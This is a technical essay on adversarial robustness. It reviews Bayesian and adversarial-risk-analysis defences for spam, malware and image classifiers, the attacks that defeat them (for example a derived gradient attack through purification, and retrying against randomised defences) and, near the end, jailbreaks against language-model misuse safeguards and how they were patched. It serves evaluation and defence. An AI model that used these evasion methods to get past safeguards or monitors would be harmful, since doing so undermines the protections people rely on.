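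On that forecast, 1,150 emails will contain X and 950 of those will be spam, so an email with X is 83% likely to be spam. An email with Y is 20% likely to be spam (50 out of 250). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the provider should block any email that is more likely to be spam than not. It therefore blocks emails with X, lets emails with Y through, and expects 5% of the spam to pass. If a sender who knows this rule adds Y to the spam, all of it passes.

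| Defence | Honest emails blocked | Forecast loss | Loss if senders know the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter alone | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Also block X | 200 | 250 | 1,200 |
| Also block X and Y | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Against informed senders, the new rule is worse than no new rule, because it blocks 200 honest emails and stops no spam.

A vaguer forecast would have worked better. If the provider expects the senders to split evenly between the two words, an email with either word is 71% likely to be spam (500 out of 700), so the provider blocks both. No spam gets through, but the provider loses 40% of the honest mail instead of 20%. Any forecast that assigns each word more than 20% of the spam leads to the same decision.

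Simulating another round of attacks doesn't fix the confident forecast. Senders who face a rule against X all add Y instead. A provider that forecasts this expects no more spam containing X, so it blocks only Y, and in the next round the senders go back to X. The forecasts alternate for as long as the provider repeats the simulation, and a sender who knows the final rule can get past it.

The two-move template of adversarial risk analysis (ARA) avoids this problem because it makes a separate forecast for each defence under consideration. The last column of the table shows the result, in which the provider blocks both words. The problem therefore comes from AB-ACRA's shortcut of taking the attacker's beliefs from the base classifier, not from the idea of holding a distribution over attackers.

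### The malware experiment

In the malware test from the 2020 version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues let the attacker change one of the 76 features of each malicious program. Accuracy was 68% on clean data and fell to 52% under attack. AB-ACRA raised accuracy under attack to 66%, recovering 14 of the 16 percentage points lost.

The paper calls the attacker in this test a worst case. He knows the base classifier's probabilities exactly and uses them to pick the change that serves him best. But he doesn't account for AB-ACRA, so he is an oblivious attacker. The 66% therefore measures how well AB-ACRA undoes an attack on the base classifier. An attack on AB-ACRA itself might have a very different result, as it did for the eleventh-class detector.

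The defender's forecast of the attacker was also unusually good, because Gallego and colleagues centred her distributions over his utilities and beliefs on the true values. She was uncertain about him but right on average, which real defenders can't ensure. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy her classifier would lose if those distributions were centred on the wrong values.

The group's earlier spam experiments come a little closer to answering that question. In the test that Rios Insua and colleagues report, ACRA, the two-class forerunner of AB-ACRA, classified 91.9% of emails correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam. Naveiro and colleagues found that ACRA missed more spam and wrongly flagged more legitimate email when the defender knew less about the adversary's strategy. A vague forecast therefore leads to more errors when the adversary behaves much as the defender expects. But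 it can help when a confident forecast would be wrong, as in the example with X and Y, where the vague forecast protected the provider.

Naveiro and colleagues also report that ACRA did better on attacked mail than an ordinary classifier did on unattacked mail. They compare the effect to that of a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A simpler explanation may be that only spammers alter their mail, so a defender who knows how they usually do it can use the alterations to identify spam. A spammer who knew this would alter his mail differently or leave it alone, and ACRA would lose part of its advantage.

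The malware case would be easy to settle. Letting every simulated attacker consult AB-ACRA would take the defender too much computation, but an evaluator only has to run it on the 77 possible versions of each malicious program, or 77,000 runs for 1,000 programs, plus repeats. These runs would give nearly the exact best response for an attacker within the stated limits, which nobody can compute for a neural network that classifies images.

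The repeats are necessary because AB-ACRA draws random samples, so the same program can get different verdicts. Suppose each of a program's 77 versions passes 10% of the time by chance. If the evaluator tries each version once, at least one will pass in more than 99.9% of cases. Although any version the attacker sends has only a 10% chance of passing, she might conclude that he always wins. She should run each version many times, choose the one that passes most often, and then score it on fresh runs.

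### Networks trained against a distribution of attacks

For images, Gallego and colleagues tested their large-scale training method on MNIST but reported the results as curves, without stating the accuracies. The figures that can be compared come from Arce and colleagues, who trained small Bayesian networks on MNIST and limited the attacker by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Their main table uses a limit of 2, which lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white or shift all 784 pixels by about 7% of the black-to-white range.

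| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture channel | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Learned channel | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Offline purification | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Online purification | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The noisy, mixture and learned channels are all proactive, so the defender uses them only in training. An attacker who follows the trained network's gradients is therefore attacking the whole defence. (In the rows for the noisy and learned channels, half of the training examples were not attacked.) The circularity in the spam example also doesn't arise in the same way, because the simulated attacks respond to the network as it changes during training. These three results are therefore much better evidence than the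 malware result.

The mixture channel is the most interesting of them because it was evidently useful without predicting the attack correctly. In training, it added only random noise 40% of the time and made a one-step attack of size 1 the other 60%, using each of three loss functions equally often. The attacker in the test took 50 steps and could make changes twice as large, and the network still classified 70% of the images correctly. This fits the suggestion that a broad distribution of training attacks comes closer to the worst case than one weak attack does. It doesn't show that beliefs about attackers' goals help, because the channel doesn't include any.

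It is also unclear how much the variety contributed. The mixture did only three points better than one-step attacks with noise, and the standard deviations were two and six points. Arce and colleagues computed them over three test sets, so they may not reflect how much retraining the networks would change the results. The learned channel, which assumes the least about the attacker, did worst of the three on MNIST.

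The biggest difference in the table is between adversarial training, at 14%, and its noisy counterpart, at 67%. Arce and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their probabilistic formulation lets a network learn more from attacked inputs. But noise can also help by itself, since training on noisy images usually makes a network less sensitive to small changes. Their tables include no network trained on noise without attacks, so readers cannot tell how many of the 53 points noise alone would have gained. The two networks also differ in more than whether the attack was random, because according to their supplement, the unattacked half of the noisy network's training images had noise added too, whereas adversarial training used clean ones.

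The evidence that this training protects against unfamiliar kinds of attack is weaker than it seems. One test attack tries to increase the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The mixture-trained network kept 94% accuracy under this attack, but the undefended network kept 89%. Another attack, PGD+, uses 25 steps to cause errors and 25 to increase entropy, and it left the undefended network with 53% accuracy. Plain PGD was by far the most damaging of the four attacks on MNIST. All four follow gradients. The table reports average accuracy for each attack separately, so a white-box attacker who could choose the best attack for each image would do at least a little better than those figures suggest.

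The benefit also varied between datasets. Arce and colleagues tested the same defences on models that predict numbers, measuring the typical size of the error. On Californian housing data, 50-step PGD raised the undefended model's error from 0.20 to 0.43. The model trained with the mixture channel did worse under the same attack, with an error of 0.52. Against PGD+, however, the defence reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.63.

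### A weak version of adversarial training

Adversarial training did surprisingly badly in these experiments, which makes the other defences look good. On the Californian data its error under 50-step PGD was 1.69, about four times that of the undefended model. On MNIST it lost nine points of accuracy even without an attack. Its probabilities were also poor. Arce and colleagues score them by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better, and giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would score 2.30. On clean images the adversarially trained network scored 2.82, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network. It classified 87% of those images correctly, so it was extremely confident in many of its mistakes.

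The most likely reason is that this network trained only on one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. *Towards Fast and Robust Adversarial Training for Image Classification* (Chen, 2020) describes one-step training as prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. Chen avoids this by checking robustness during training and stopping in time. The table doesn't quite fit this explanation, though, because a network that has overfitted in this way usually still does well against one-step attacks, and this one reached only 44%. Poor tuning, or training attacks much weaker than the test attacks, would explain the figures at least as well.

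A fair comparison would use multi-step adversarial training on the same network at the same L2 limit, but Arce and colleagues don't report one. The best-known figure for multi-step training on MNIST is 93.2%, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under 40 steps of PGD. That attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which allows a total L2 distance of up to 8.4 but can't turn even one pixel from black to white. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so the 93.2% can't simply replace the 14%. But the L2 limit of 2 doesn't look like the harder test. One step at that limit left an undefended network with 32% accuracy, while one step at 0.3 per pixel left another with 6.4%. Competent multi-step training would probably do better than 14%, though it might not reach the mixture channel's 70%.

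The weaker version was a practical choice because it needed less computation. Each step of an attack needs another gradient, so training on 40-step attacks takes roughly 20 times as much gradient computation as training on one-step attacks. The mixture channel needed less than twice as much time per batch as ordinary training. For a defender who lacks the compute for multi-step training, the results are good evidence that varying low-compute attacks and adding noise is better than repeating a single one.

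The reported gains don't show that a probability model protects better than a worst-case defence. The PGD attacker tries to maximise the network's loss, so its goal is directly opposed to the defender's, and no prior can beat the true worst-case defence against its best response. The mixture channel's 56-point lead therefore mostly measures how far this adversarial training fell short of the worst-case defence.

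### Attacks that went around the purification step

The two purification defences, the offline and online variants of the reactive form, have the highest accuracy under PGD. They infer the possible originals of each input before classifying it, so an attacker who knows the defence should attack the inference and the network together. Arce and colleagues describe no such attack. Their attacks appear to follow only the network's gradients, in which case the 81% accuracy for online purification was measured against an attacker unaware of the defence.

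They present purification only as a conceptual check and rest their main claims on the proactive defences. But readers who compare the rows of the table will naturally conclude that purification is the most robust defence listed.

The attack they left out isn't hard to write down. Because the defence uses training images as the possible originals, its prediction for an input x′, at one setting of the network's parameters, is

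P(y|x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ · p(y|xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th stored image and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the channel would turn xᵢ into cᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The weight wᵢ is then proportional to exp(−‖x′ − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²), so stored images whose attacked versions lie close to x′ count most. Let c̄ be the weighted average of all the cᵢ. Differentiating gives

∇P(y|x′) = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ wᵢ · p(y|xᵢ) · (cᵢ − c̄).

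If y is the correct label, the attacker moves x′ against this gradient, away from the stored images that support y and towards those that support other labels. The network's gradient at x′ doesn't contain this information, because the defended classifier applies the network only to stored images when it predicts, not to x′.

When σ is small, nearly all the weight may fall on one stored image. Its cᵢ then almost equals c̄, and the gradient nearly vanishes. An attacker would recognise this as an obfuscated gradient and use a larger σ in his own copy while he searched. The defence also compares each input with a random sample of 100 training images, but he could average the gradient over many samples.

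The computing time may explain why the experiment is missing. Online purification took 2.47 seconds per MNIST image, more than 1,000 times as long as ordinary prediction. A 50-step attack through the whole system would take at least two minutes per image, or about 34 hours for 1,000 images on one graphics processor. A serious attacker could still run it, and may need only one image.

The results on wine, where the models predict quality scores from chemical measurements, also suggest that the attack missed the defence.

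| Defence | Error without attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.32 | 15.19 | 22.47 |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 0.76 | 6.75 | 6.46 | 8.60 |
| Mixture channel | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Learned channel | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Online purification | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.08 |

The one-step attack multiplied the undefended model's error by 20. With online purification, the error was 1.07 under the attack and 1.11 without it. An attacker who knew the whole system could have caused an error of 1.11 by leaving the input alone. This suggests that the one-step attack was not the best response to the defended model, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

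A steady error may reflect real robustness rather than a hidden weakness. A model that gave every wine the same score would be immune to attack but useless. Averaging over many stored examples makes predictions somewhat more alike, and Arce and colleagues blame oversmoothing for purification's lower accuracy on clean images. Some of purification's apparent robustness is therefore probably real, but it comes with a loss of accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. On the wine data that loss is too large, because even the learned channel's worst error, 0.96, is lower than online purification's best.

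The proactive models faced a direct attack on the wine data, but the attack may have been weak. Fifty steps of PGD did slightly less damage than one step against the mixture channel, and the same is true of every other row except purification. More steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the search was probably not well tuned for this data. PGD+ produced an error of 1.53 where plain PGD produced 1.09.

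Purification also did worse than the mixture and learned channels, at every attack strength, when the attacker targeted the network's uncertainty. Arce and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which the network had never learned to classify. The attacker made digits look uncertain and clothing look certain. The researchers then discarded the half of the inputs with the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest.

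Two earlier defences that clean up an image before classifying it, PixelDefend and the denoiser that Athalye and Carlini attacked, lost most or all of their accuracy to attacks on the whole system. Neither used an explicit model of the attacker, and both were tested on harder images than MNIST digits. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 81% until someone has tested this defence against an attack on the whole system.

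### A test that would decide the matter

In a decisive experiment, the evaluator would finalise the defence, including its prior, and then give all of it to an attacker who didn't design it. For AB-ACRA, the attacker would try every permitted change. For purification, the attacker would follow the gradient through the stored images. For a proactive defence, the attacker would run several algorithms with many restarts against the finished network. If a defence is random, the attacker would optimise the average outcome over many draws, and the evaluator would score the attack on new draws. The evaluator would count an input as misclassified if any attack on it succeeded.

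The worst-case defence should use the same network as the prior-based defence and average its predictions over the same number of parameter samples, so that the two differ only in how they treat the attacker. It should be trained on multi-step attacks, with steps and restarts added until they no longer improve its accuracy against new attacks. The results should also include each defence's loss of performance when nobody attacks, because a prior-based defence that does slightly worse under attack may still be preferable if it blocks far less legitimate mail.

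This contest would be uninformative if every attacker were fully opposed to the defender, so the experiment also needs attackers who know the defence just as well but have their own goals and costs. The evaluator should then deliberately centre the defender's prior about those goals and costs on the wrong values, slightly off at first and then further off. Gallego and colleagues tested only a correctly centred prior.

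The example with X and Y shows what such a test could measure. Suppose the provider's 5% is no longer a guess about which word senders prefer, but an estimate of how many can use Y at all. The others can't use it because it puts off the people they want to defraud. They know that the new rule blocks X, but they have no better option, so none of their spam arrives. If q is the real share who can use Y, blocking X alone costs

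200 + 1,000q

while blocking both words costs 400. At the estimated 5%, blocking X alone costs 250, even though every sender knows the rule. If the real share is 10%, it costs 300 and is still the better choice. The advantage disappears at 20%, and at 50% the loss is 700. An experiment that plotted this curve for a real classifier would tell a defender how wrong she could be about her attackers before she would have done better to prepare for the worst.

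## Whether model averaging and randomness protect a defence the attacker knows

Two features of Bayesian defences might protect a classifier even if the defender's forecast of attackers is wrong. Many of these defences average the predictions of a large number of networks, and fooling all the networks might be harder than fooling one. Some also draw random numbers each time they classify an input, so nobody can know in advance exactly which classifier will process it.

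### Attacking the average outcome

Miller and colleagues thought an attacker would need an insider's help to learn about a detector. Randomness seems to protect against even an insider. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie et al., 2017) describes a defence that resizes each image to a random size and puts it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still doesn't know the size and position in advance, because the system only picks them when the image arrives.

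But he doesn't need to know the draw if he can find an image that works for most draws. The standard way to look for one is expectation over transformation. Let f(x′, r) be the class probabilities for input x′ when the random draw is r. The attacker searches the allowed inputs for the x′ that maximises

L( average over r of f(x′, r), y )

where L is the loss and y the correct label. At each step he makes a few random draws of his own, averages the predictions and follows the gradient of the loss. He makes fresh draws for the next step, so the image can't become tailored to a few of them.

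Xie and colleagues' defence has about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they bypassed the defence by optimising over the whole distribution of combinations.

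The same formula works against a Bayesian classifier if r stands for a set of parameters drawn from the posterior. But the attacker must choose carefully what to average. Suppose a two-class classifier averages ten networks, and the attacker is choosing between two altered images.

| | Probability each network gives the right class | Average of the ten losses | Average prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
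| Image 1 | 0.9 from nine networks, one in a billion from the tenth | 2.17 | 0.81 | right |
| Image 2 | 0.3 from all ten | 1.20 | 0.30 | wrong |

If the attacker maximises the average of the networks' losses, he picks image 1 and fails, because the loss of one badly fooled network dominates the average. Maximising the loss of the average prediction, as in the formula, leads him to pick image 2, which succeeds.

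### Bayesian neural networks under attack

By 2022 several groups had reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attack without any special training. Feng, Rudner and colleagues tested this in *Attacking Bayes* (2024), using four methods of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate but is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in the network. The other two methods are forms of variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, either over the parameters or over the functions the network can compute.

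The attacker knew the model and could draw samples from its posterior. The attack ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the average prediction, using ten parameter samples per step, while the classifier averaged 100. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 for MNIST digits and 0.1 for FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The table gives the accuracy of a small network of the same design under each method.

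| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational, parameters | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Variational, functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |

The CIFAR-10 test used a larger network, and the three methods that could handle it kept between 4% and 5% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training.

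Feng and colleagues also re-ran the code behind earlier claims by Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) that networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 96% accuracy on MNIST under a one-step attack and 97% under 40 steps of PGD. The longer attack did less damage, which is a familiar warning sign of a faulty evaluation. The code averaged gradients instead of predictions, and very large scores inside the network caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.

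The code also applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. With ten classes, a second application squeezes every probability into the range from 9% to 23%, so changing a confident right answer to a confident wrong one raises the loss by only 1. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy fell to 12% under a one-step attack and 2% under a 40-step attack.

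Carbone and colleagues expected robustness because, in theory, the averaged gradient should vanish as the amount of data goes to infinity. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory, but it doesn't seem to describe networks trained on real datasets. The defences probably failed because networks drawn from one posterior have learned from the same data and share most of their weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner's attacks carried over between separately trained detectors, which also suggests shared weaknesses.

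These results help explain the gains from the adversarial channel. The undefended MNIST network in those experiments was also Bayesian and kept only 6% accuracy under PGD, so averaging alone can't explain the mixture channel's 70%. Averaging might still help a network trained on attacked inputs, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

### Attacks on the stated uncertainty

A Bayesian classifier also estimates its own uncertainty. If attacked inputs look unlike the training data, the networks' predictions for them may differ, and the defender can reject inputs whose predictions are too uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets of images, half of which had been attacked. They rejected the most uncertain images first, varied the share rejected from 0 to 99%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across those shares. A perfect detector would score 87.5, random rejection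 50, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5.

Their attack, PGD+, first makes the classifier err and then makes it confident. On MNIST, dropout scored 27 and the two variational methods 20 and 18, so all three rejected clean images more readily than attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 on MNIST, a little better than chance, but 41 on images of clothing. The four methods had scored between 75 and 89 on MNIST under a one-step attack, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have concluded that the detectors worked.

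The statisticians who proposed the adversarial channel have reached a similar conclusion about undefended Bayesian models. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe an attack that can steer any average the model reports, including its uncertainty. Let μ(x′) be that average for input x′ and G the value the attacker wants. He minimises (μ(x′) − G)², whose gradient is

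2 · (μ(x′) − G) · ∇μ(x′).

He can't compute either factor exactly, but he can estimate both from posterior samples. He uses separate samples for each, because shared errors would bias their product.

In one test, a Bayesian linear regression predicted Californian house values, and the attacker wanted each prediction to equal twice the average value. The typical gap between prediction and target was 2.27 without an attack. It fell to 0.36 when the attacker could change the inputs by a total L2 distance of 0.2, and to 0.025 at a distance of 0.5. In another test, a winery slightly misreported a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency that used a small Bayesian network. This raised the agency's estimated probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

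Arce and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty of a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST. The network was normally much less certain about pictures of letters, which it had never learned, than about digits. Changing digits by an L2 distance of 0.5 made the network so uncertain about them that a defender could hardly use uncertainty to tell them from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by less than 2% of that range. Making the network certain about letters was harder, but changing them by the same distance also nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between letters and digits.

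Some uncertainty is harder to manipulate. In the linear model, one part of a prediction's variance depends on how far the input lies from the training data, and another represents noise in the outcome. The attacker can change only the first part, which is close to zero when the training data are plentiful and varied. In a simulated regression, Arce and colleagues found no successful attack on the variance when the attacker lacked the defender's prior and data. But when the attacker lacked only the architecture of the wine network, attacks on its average prediction worked almost as well as with full knowledge. Hiding the model therefore helps in some cases but is unreliable as a protection.

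### Choosing between defences at random

A classifier that averages many networks gives the attacker a single fixed target. A defender can instead pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. In the earlier example, defence A lost 0.1 to attack 1 and 0.9 to attack 2, and defence B the reverse. If the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to choose between them, her worst expected loss drops from 0.9 to 0.5, even if the attacker knows the odds.

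Tossing the coin works only if the attacker has to choose his attack before it lands and has no attack that works against both defences. If a third attack inflicted a loss of 0.8 on each defence, the defender would lose 0.8 however the coin landed. Even without that third attack, the coin helps less in this example than the worst-case defence, which lost 0.4 to either attack.

A defender has no reason to choose at random between defences A and B if her forecast of attacks doesn't depend on her choice. Her expected loss from randomising is a weighted average of her expected losses from A and from B, so at least one of them is as good as the mixture. Randomising can have a lower expected loss than both only if she expects attackers to respond to it. An adversarial risk analysis (ARA) can allow for this if it treats the odds of using A or B as part of the defence and simulates the attacker's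 response to each set of odds.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result for two classes. Their attacker knows the odds and doesn't randomise. His score is the error rate minus a small penalty, either for each input he alters or for the distance he moves it. No pair of a single classifier and a single attack is then an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by changing. The defender can also improve on any single classifier by sometimes using a second one, chosen as her best reply to the best attack on the first. The theorem measures improvement by the attacker's score, so it doesn't strictly guarantee fewer errors.

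Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and drop the attacker's costs. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, they prove that

min over mixtures of [ max over attacks of the loss ] = max over attacks of [ min over mixtures of the loss ]

where "min" stands for a value the defender can approach as closely as she likes. On the left, the attacker sees the defender's odds before he acts, and on the right she sees his. Since the two sides are equal, a defender who has found the best odds loses nothing by publishing them.

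Their example shows a benefit of mixing classifiers and a limit to it. Half of the items are negative and lie at 0 on a line, and the rest are positive, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" below −½ and the other above ½, and under attack each is always wrong. If the defender picks between them with a coin flip, negative items are misclassified only half the time, but positive items are still always misclassified, so the error rate drops to ¾. Yet a classifier that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time.

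For any random classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack. Let p(x) be the chance that the random classifier labels x positive. The defender could get the same chances by drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and labelling x positive whenever p(x) exceeds t. Whatever t is, the attacker's best move is the allowed input with the lowest p for a positive item and the highest p for a negative one, so hiding t doesn't help her. The random classifier's error under attack is therefore the average of the errors at the different thresholds, and at least one threshold has an error no higher than that average.

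The argument holds only if all successful attacks are worth the same to the attacker. If some are worth more, his best move can depend on t, because he might try a more valuable attack against a lenient threshold and a less valuable one against a strict threshold. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, where different types of attacker value attacks differently, the optimal defence is to choose randomly among threshold classifiers.

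With more than two classes, the defender can take a majority vote over the random draws. If the majority is wrong about an attacked input, at least half of the draws are wrong about it, so the vote's error under attack is at most twice that of the random classifier. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a practical version, in which the defender makes the draws in advance and uses the same ones to vote on every input. The same input then always gets the same label, which matters in critical decisions. But the defender must run the network once for every draw, whereas a random choice requires only one run.

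Pinot and colleagues also reported a large gain in practice. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on images that fooled the first, and used the second for 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the two networks together kept 55% accuracy under PGD adapted to the pair, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the pair was slightly less accurate than adversarial training alone, at 80% compared with 83%.

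*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the adapted attack had been too weak. Suppose moving an input 0.9 to the right fools one classifier, moving it 0.9 upwards fools the other, and the limit is 1. The average gradient points diagonally, so an attacker who follows it moves the input about 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier, although he could have fooled one by moving it right. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. They trained new pairs of classifiers by the same recipe and got these results on CIFAR-10.

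| Network design | Single network, PGD | Random pair, adapted PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46% | 61% | 41% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49% | 59% | 45% |
| VGG-16 | 49% | 58% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 | 52% | 62% | 47% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 52% | 64% | 49% |

In a test with ResNet-20 that varied the odds of using each network, accuracy under ARC was always highest when the defender never used the second one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a second classifier that is an exact best reply and an attacker who faces a penalty. But the result removes the main practical evidence that randomising helped. It also shows that an evaluator can take randomness into account and still maximise the wrong average, because the attacker wants to maximise the average number of errors, not the average loss.

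For a finite list of attacks and defences, the best odds are easy to compute. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) tabulates the results of known attacks against known defences and solves the game by linear programming. But the solution protects the defender only against attacks in the table. A table that included adapted PGD but not ARC would have led to the wrong odds for these pairs.

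### Repeated attempts

An average over random draws is a poor measure of security if the attacker can try again. Suppose he has an input that gets through 5% of the time and the defence makes a fresh draw at each attempt. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Against a deterministic defence, an input that failed once would fail every time, so the attacker would have to find a different one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomised defences are less secure in deployment than their deterministic counterparts. They advise designers to avoid randomness where possible in defences that must withstand white-box attackers. They also present evidence that removing randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate without weakening it, provided the defence was already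 robust.

Retrying also undoes the benefit of the coin toss. Suppose the losses in that example are the shares of malicious items that get through. Attack 2 gets 90% of items past defence A, and each of these has at least an even chance of passing on every attempt. After five attempts, about 97% or more of them have passed. An attacker who keeps retrying therefore eventually gets through all the items that would pass A alone, plus any that only B lets through.

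The defender can limit the damage by drawing less often. If she draws once for each account, a sender needs a new account to get a new draw. Tying the draw to the content of the input is less useful, because a trivial edit would produce another draw. She could also close an account after a few blocked attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the limit is three, the attacker succeeds only 14% of the time. Randomised patrols already have such a limit, because a robber who meets the guard can't keep trying.

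A random defence can also survive many attempts if each one has a tiny chance of success. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) defines resistance this way for defences against attacks on a computer's memory. Such a defence works if the attacker can succeed only by guessing a random seed and learns almost nothing about the seed from interacting with the system. With a seed of 40 random bits, a billion guesses would have less than a 0.1% chance of including the right one. Randomly resizing an image doesn't give this protection, because one altered image can work for most of the random sizes.

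### Noise with a proof

Randomised smoothing, which takes the majority verdict over many noisy copies of an input, does give a guarantee against an attacker who knows the defence. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies of x would get the label "cat", and the attacker moves x by an L2 distance of d. The noisy copies of the two images overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ, so he can't change the vote very much. However the underlying network behaves, the share that gets the label "cat" can't fall below

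Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The worst case is a network that says "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The share stays above one half, and so the verdict stays the same, as long as

d < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, no change up to 0.64 can alter the verdict. If the attacker changes the image by 0.5, at least 61% of the noisy copies still get the label "cat".

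The proof assumes a limit on how far attackers can move the input, but it doesn't require predicting what they will do. The attacker may know the network, the value of σ and the whole procedure. He should not know the particular noise samples in advance, because he could then search for an image that the network misclassifies under those samples. But the protection comes from the network's majority answer over all possible noise, not from hiding the samples. That majority is a fixed function of the input, and the defender draws samples only because she can't compute it exactly.

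Her estimate of p is therefore slightly uncertain. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which with σ = 0.5 gives a safe distance of 1.23. The attacks on MNIST in the adversarial-channel experiments went up to 2, so this guarantee would not have covered the largest of them. A larger σ extends the safe distance but makes images harder to classify. The defender also has to run the network on every copy.

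Dbouk and Shanbhag note that before Lecuyer and colleagues' work on smoothing in 2019, nobody had shown that a provable defence was feasible on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues observe that provable guarantees still cover much smaller changes than researchers use in standard attack tests. The guarantee is only that the verdict won't change, and the verdict may have been wrong to begin with. It also covers only changes that are small in L2 distance, so it doesn't apply to a fraudster who rewrites a whole email.

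## Attacker models in the design of language-model misuse safeguards

Someone who wants a language model's help with a cyberattack writes the whole request himself, so he isn't limited to small changes to an existing input. He looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked.

Jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits their usefulness to an attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks of kinds that had evaded an older safeguard. They tested them on Claude Opus 4, a model from the American developer Anthropic, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, while guessing would score 25%. They expect attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage to the answers, so this limit is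 less strict than the fixed ε of the image experiments.

Harm also depends on the user's purpose, whereas the correct label for a picture of a digit is the same whoever sends it. The same exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, can help a company test its own network or help a criminal break into it. The provider may therefore be unable to tell from the text of a request for an exploit whether to answer it.

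Attackers can retry and share what works, as with any classifier that outsiders can query. But if the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can link requests from the same account, close the account and retrain the safeguard. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within three weeks that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

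### What a flag means when attackers are rare

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier flags 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is malicious is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005 × 99,999) = 0.19%

or about one in 530. The classifier is right about nearly every request it sees, but almost everyone it flags is innocent.

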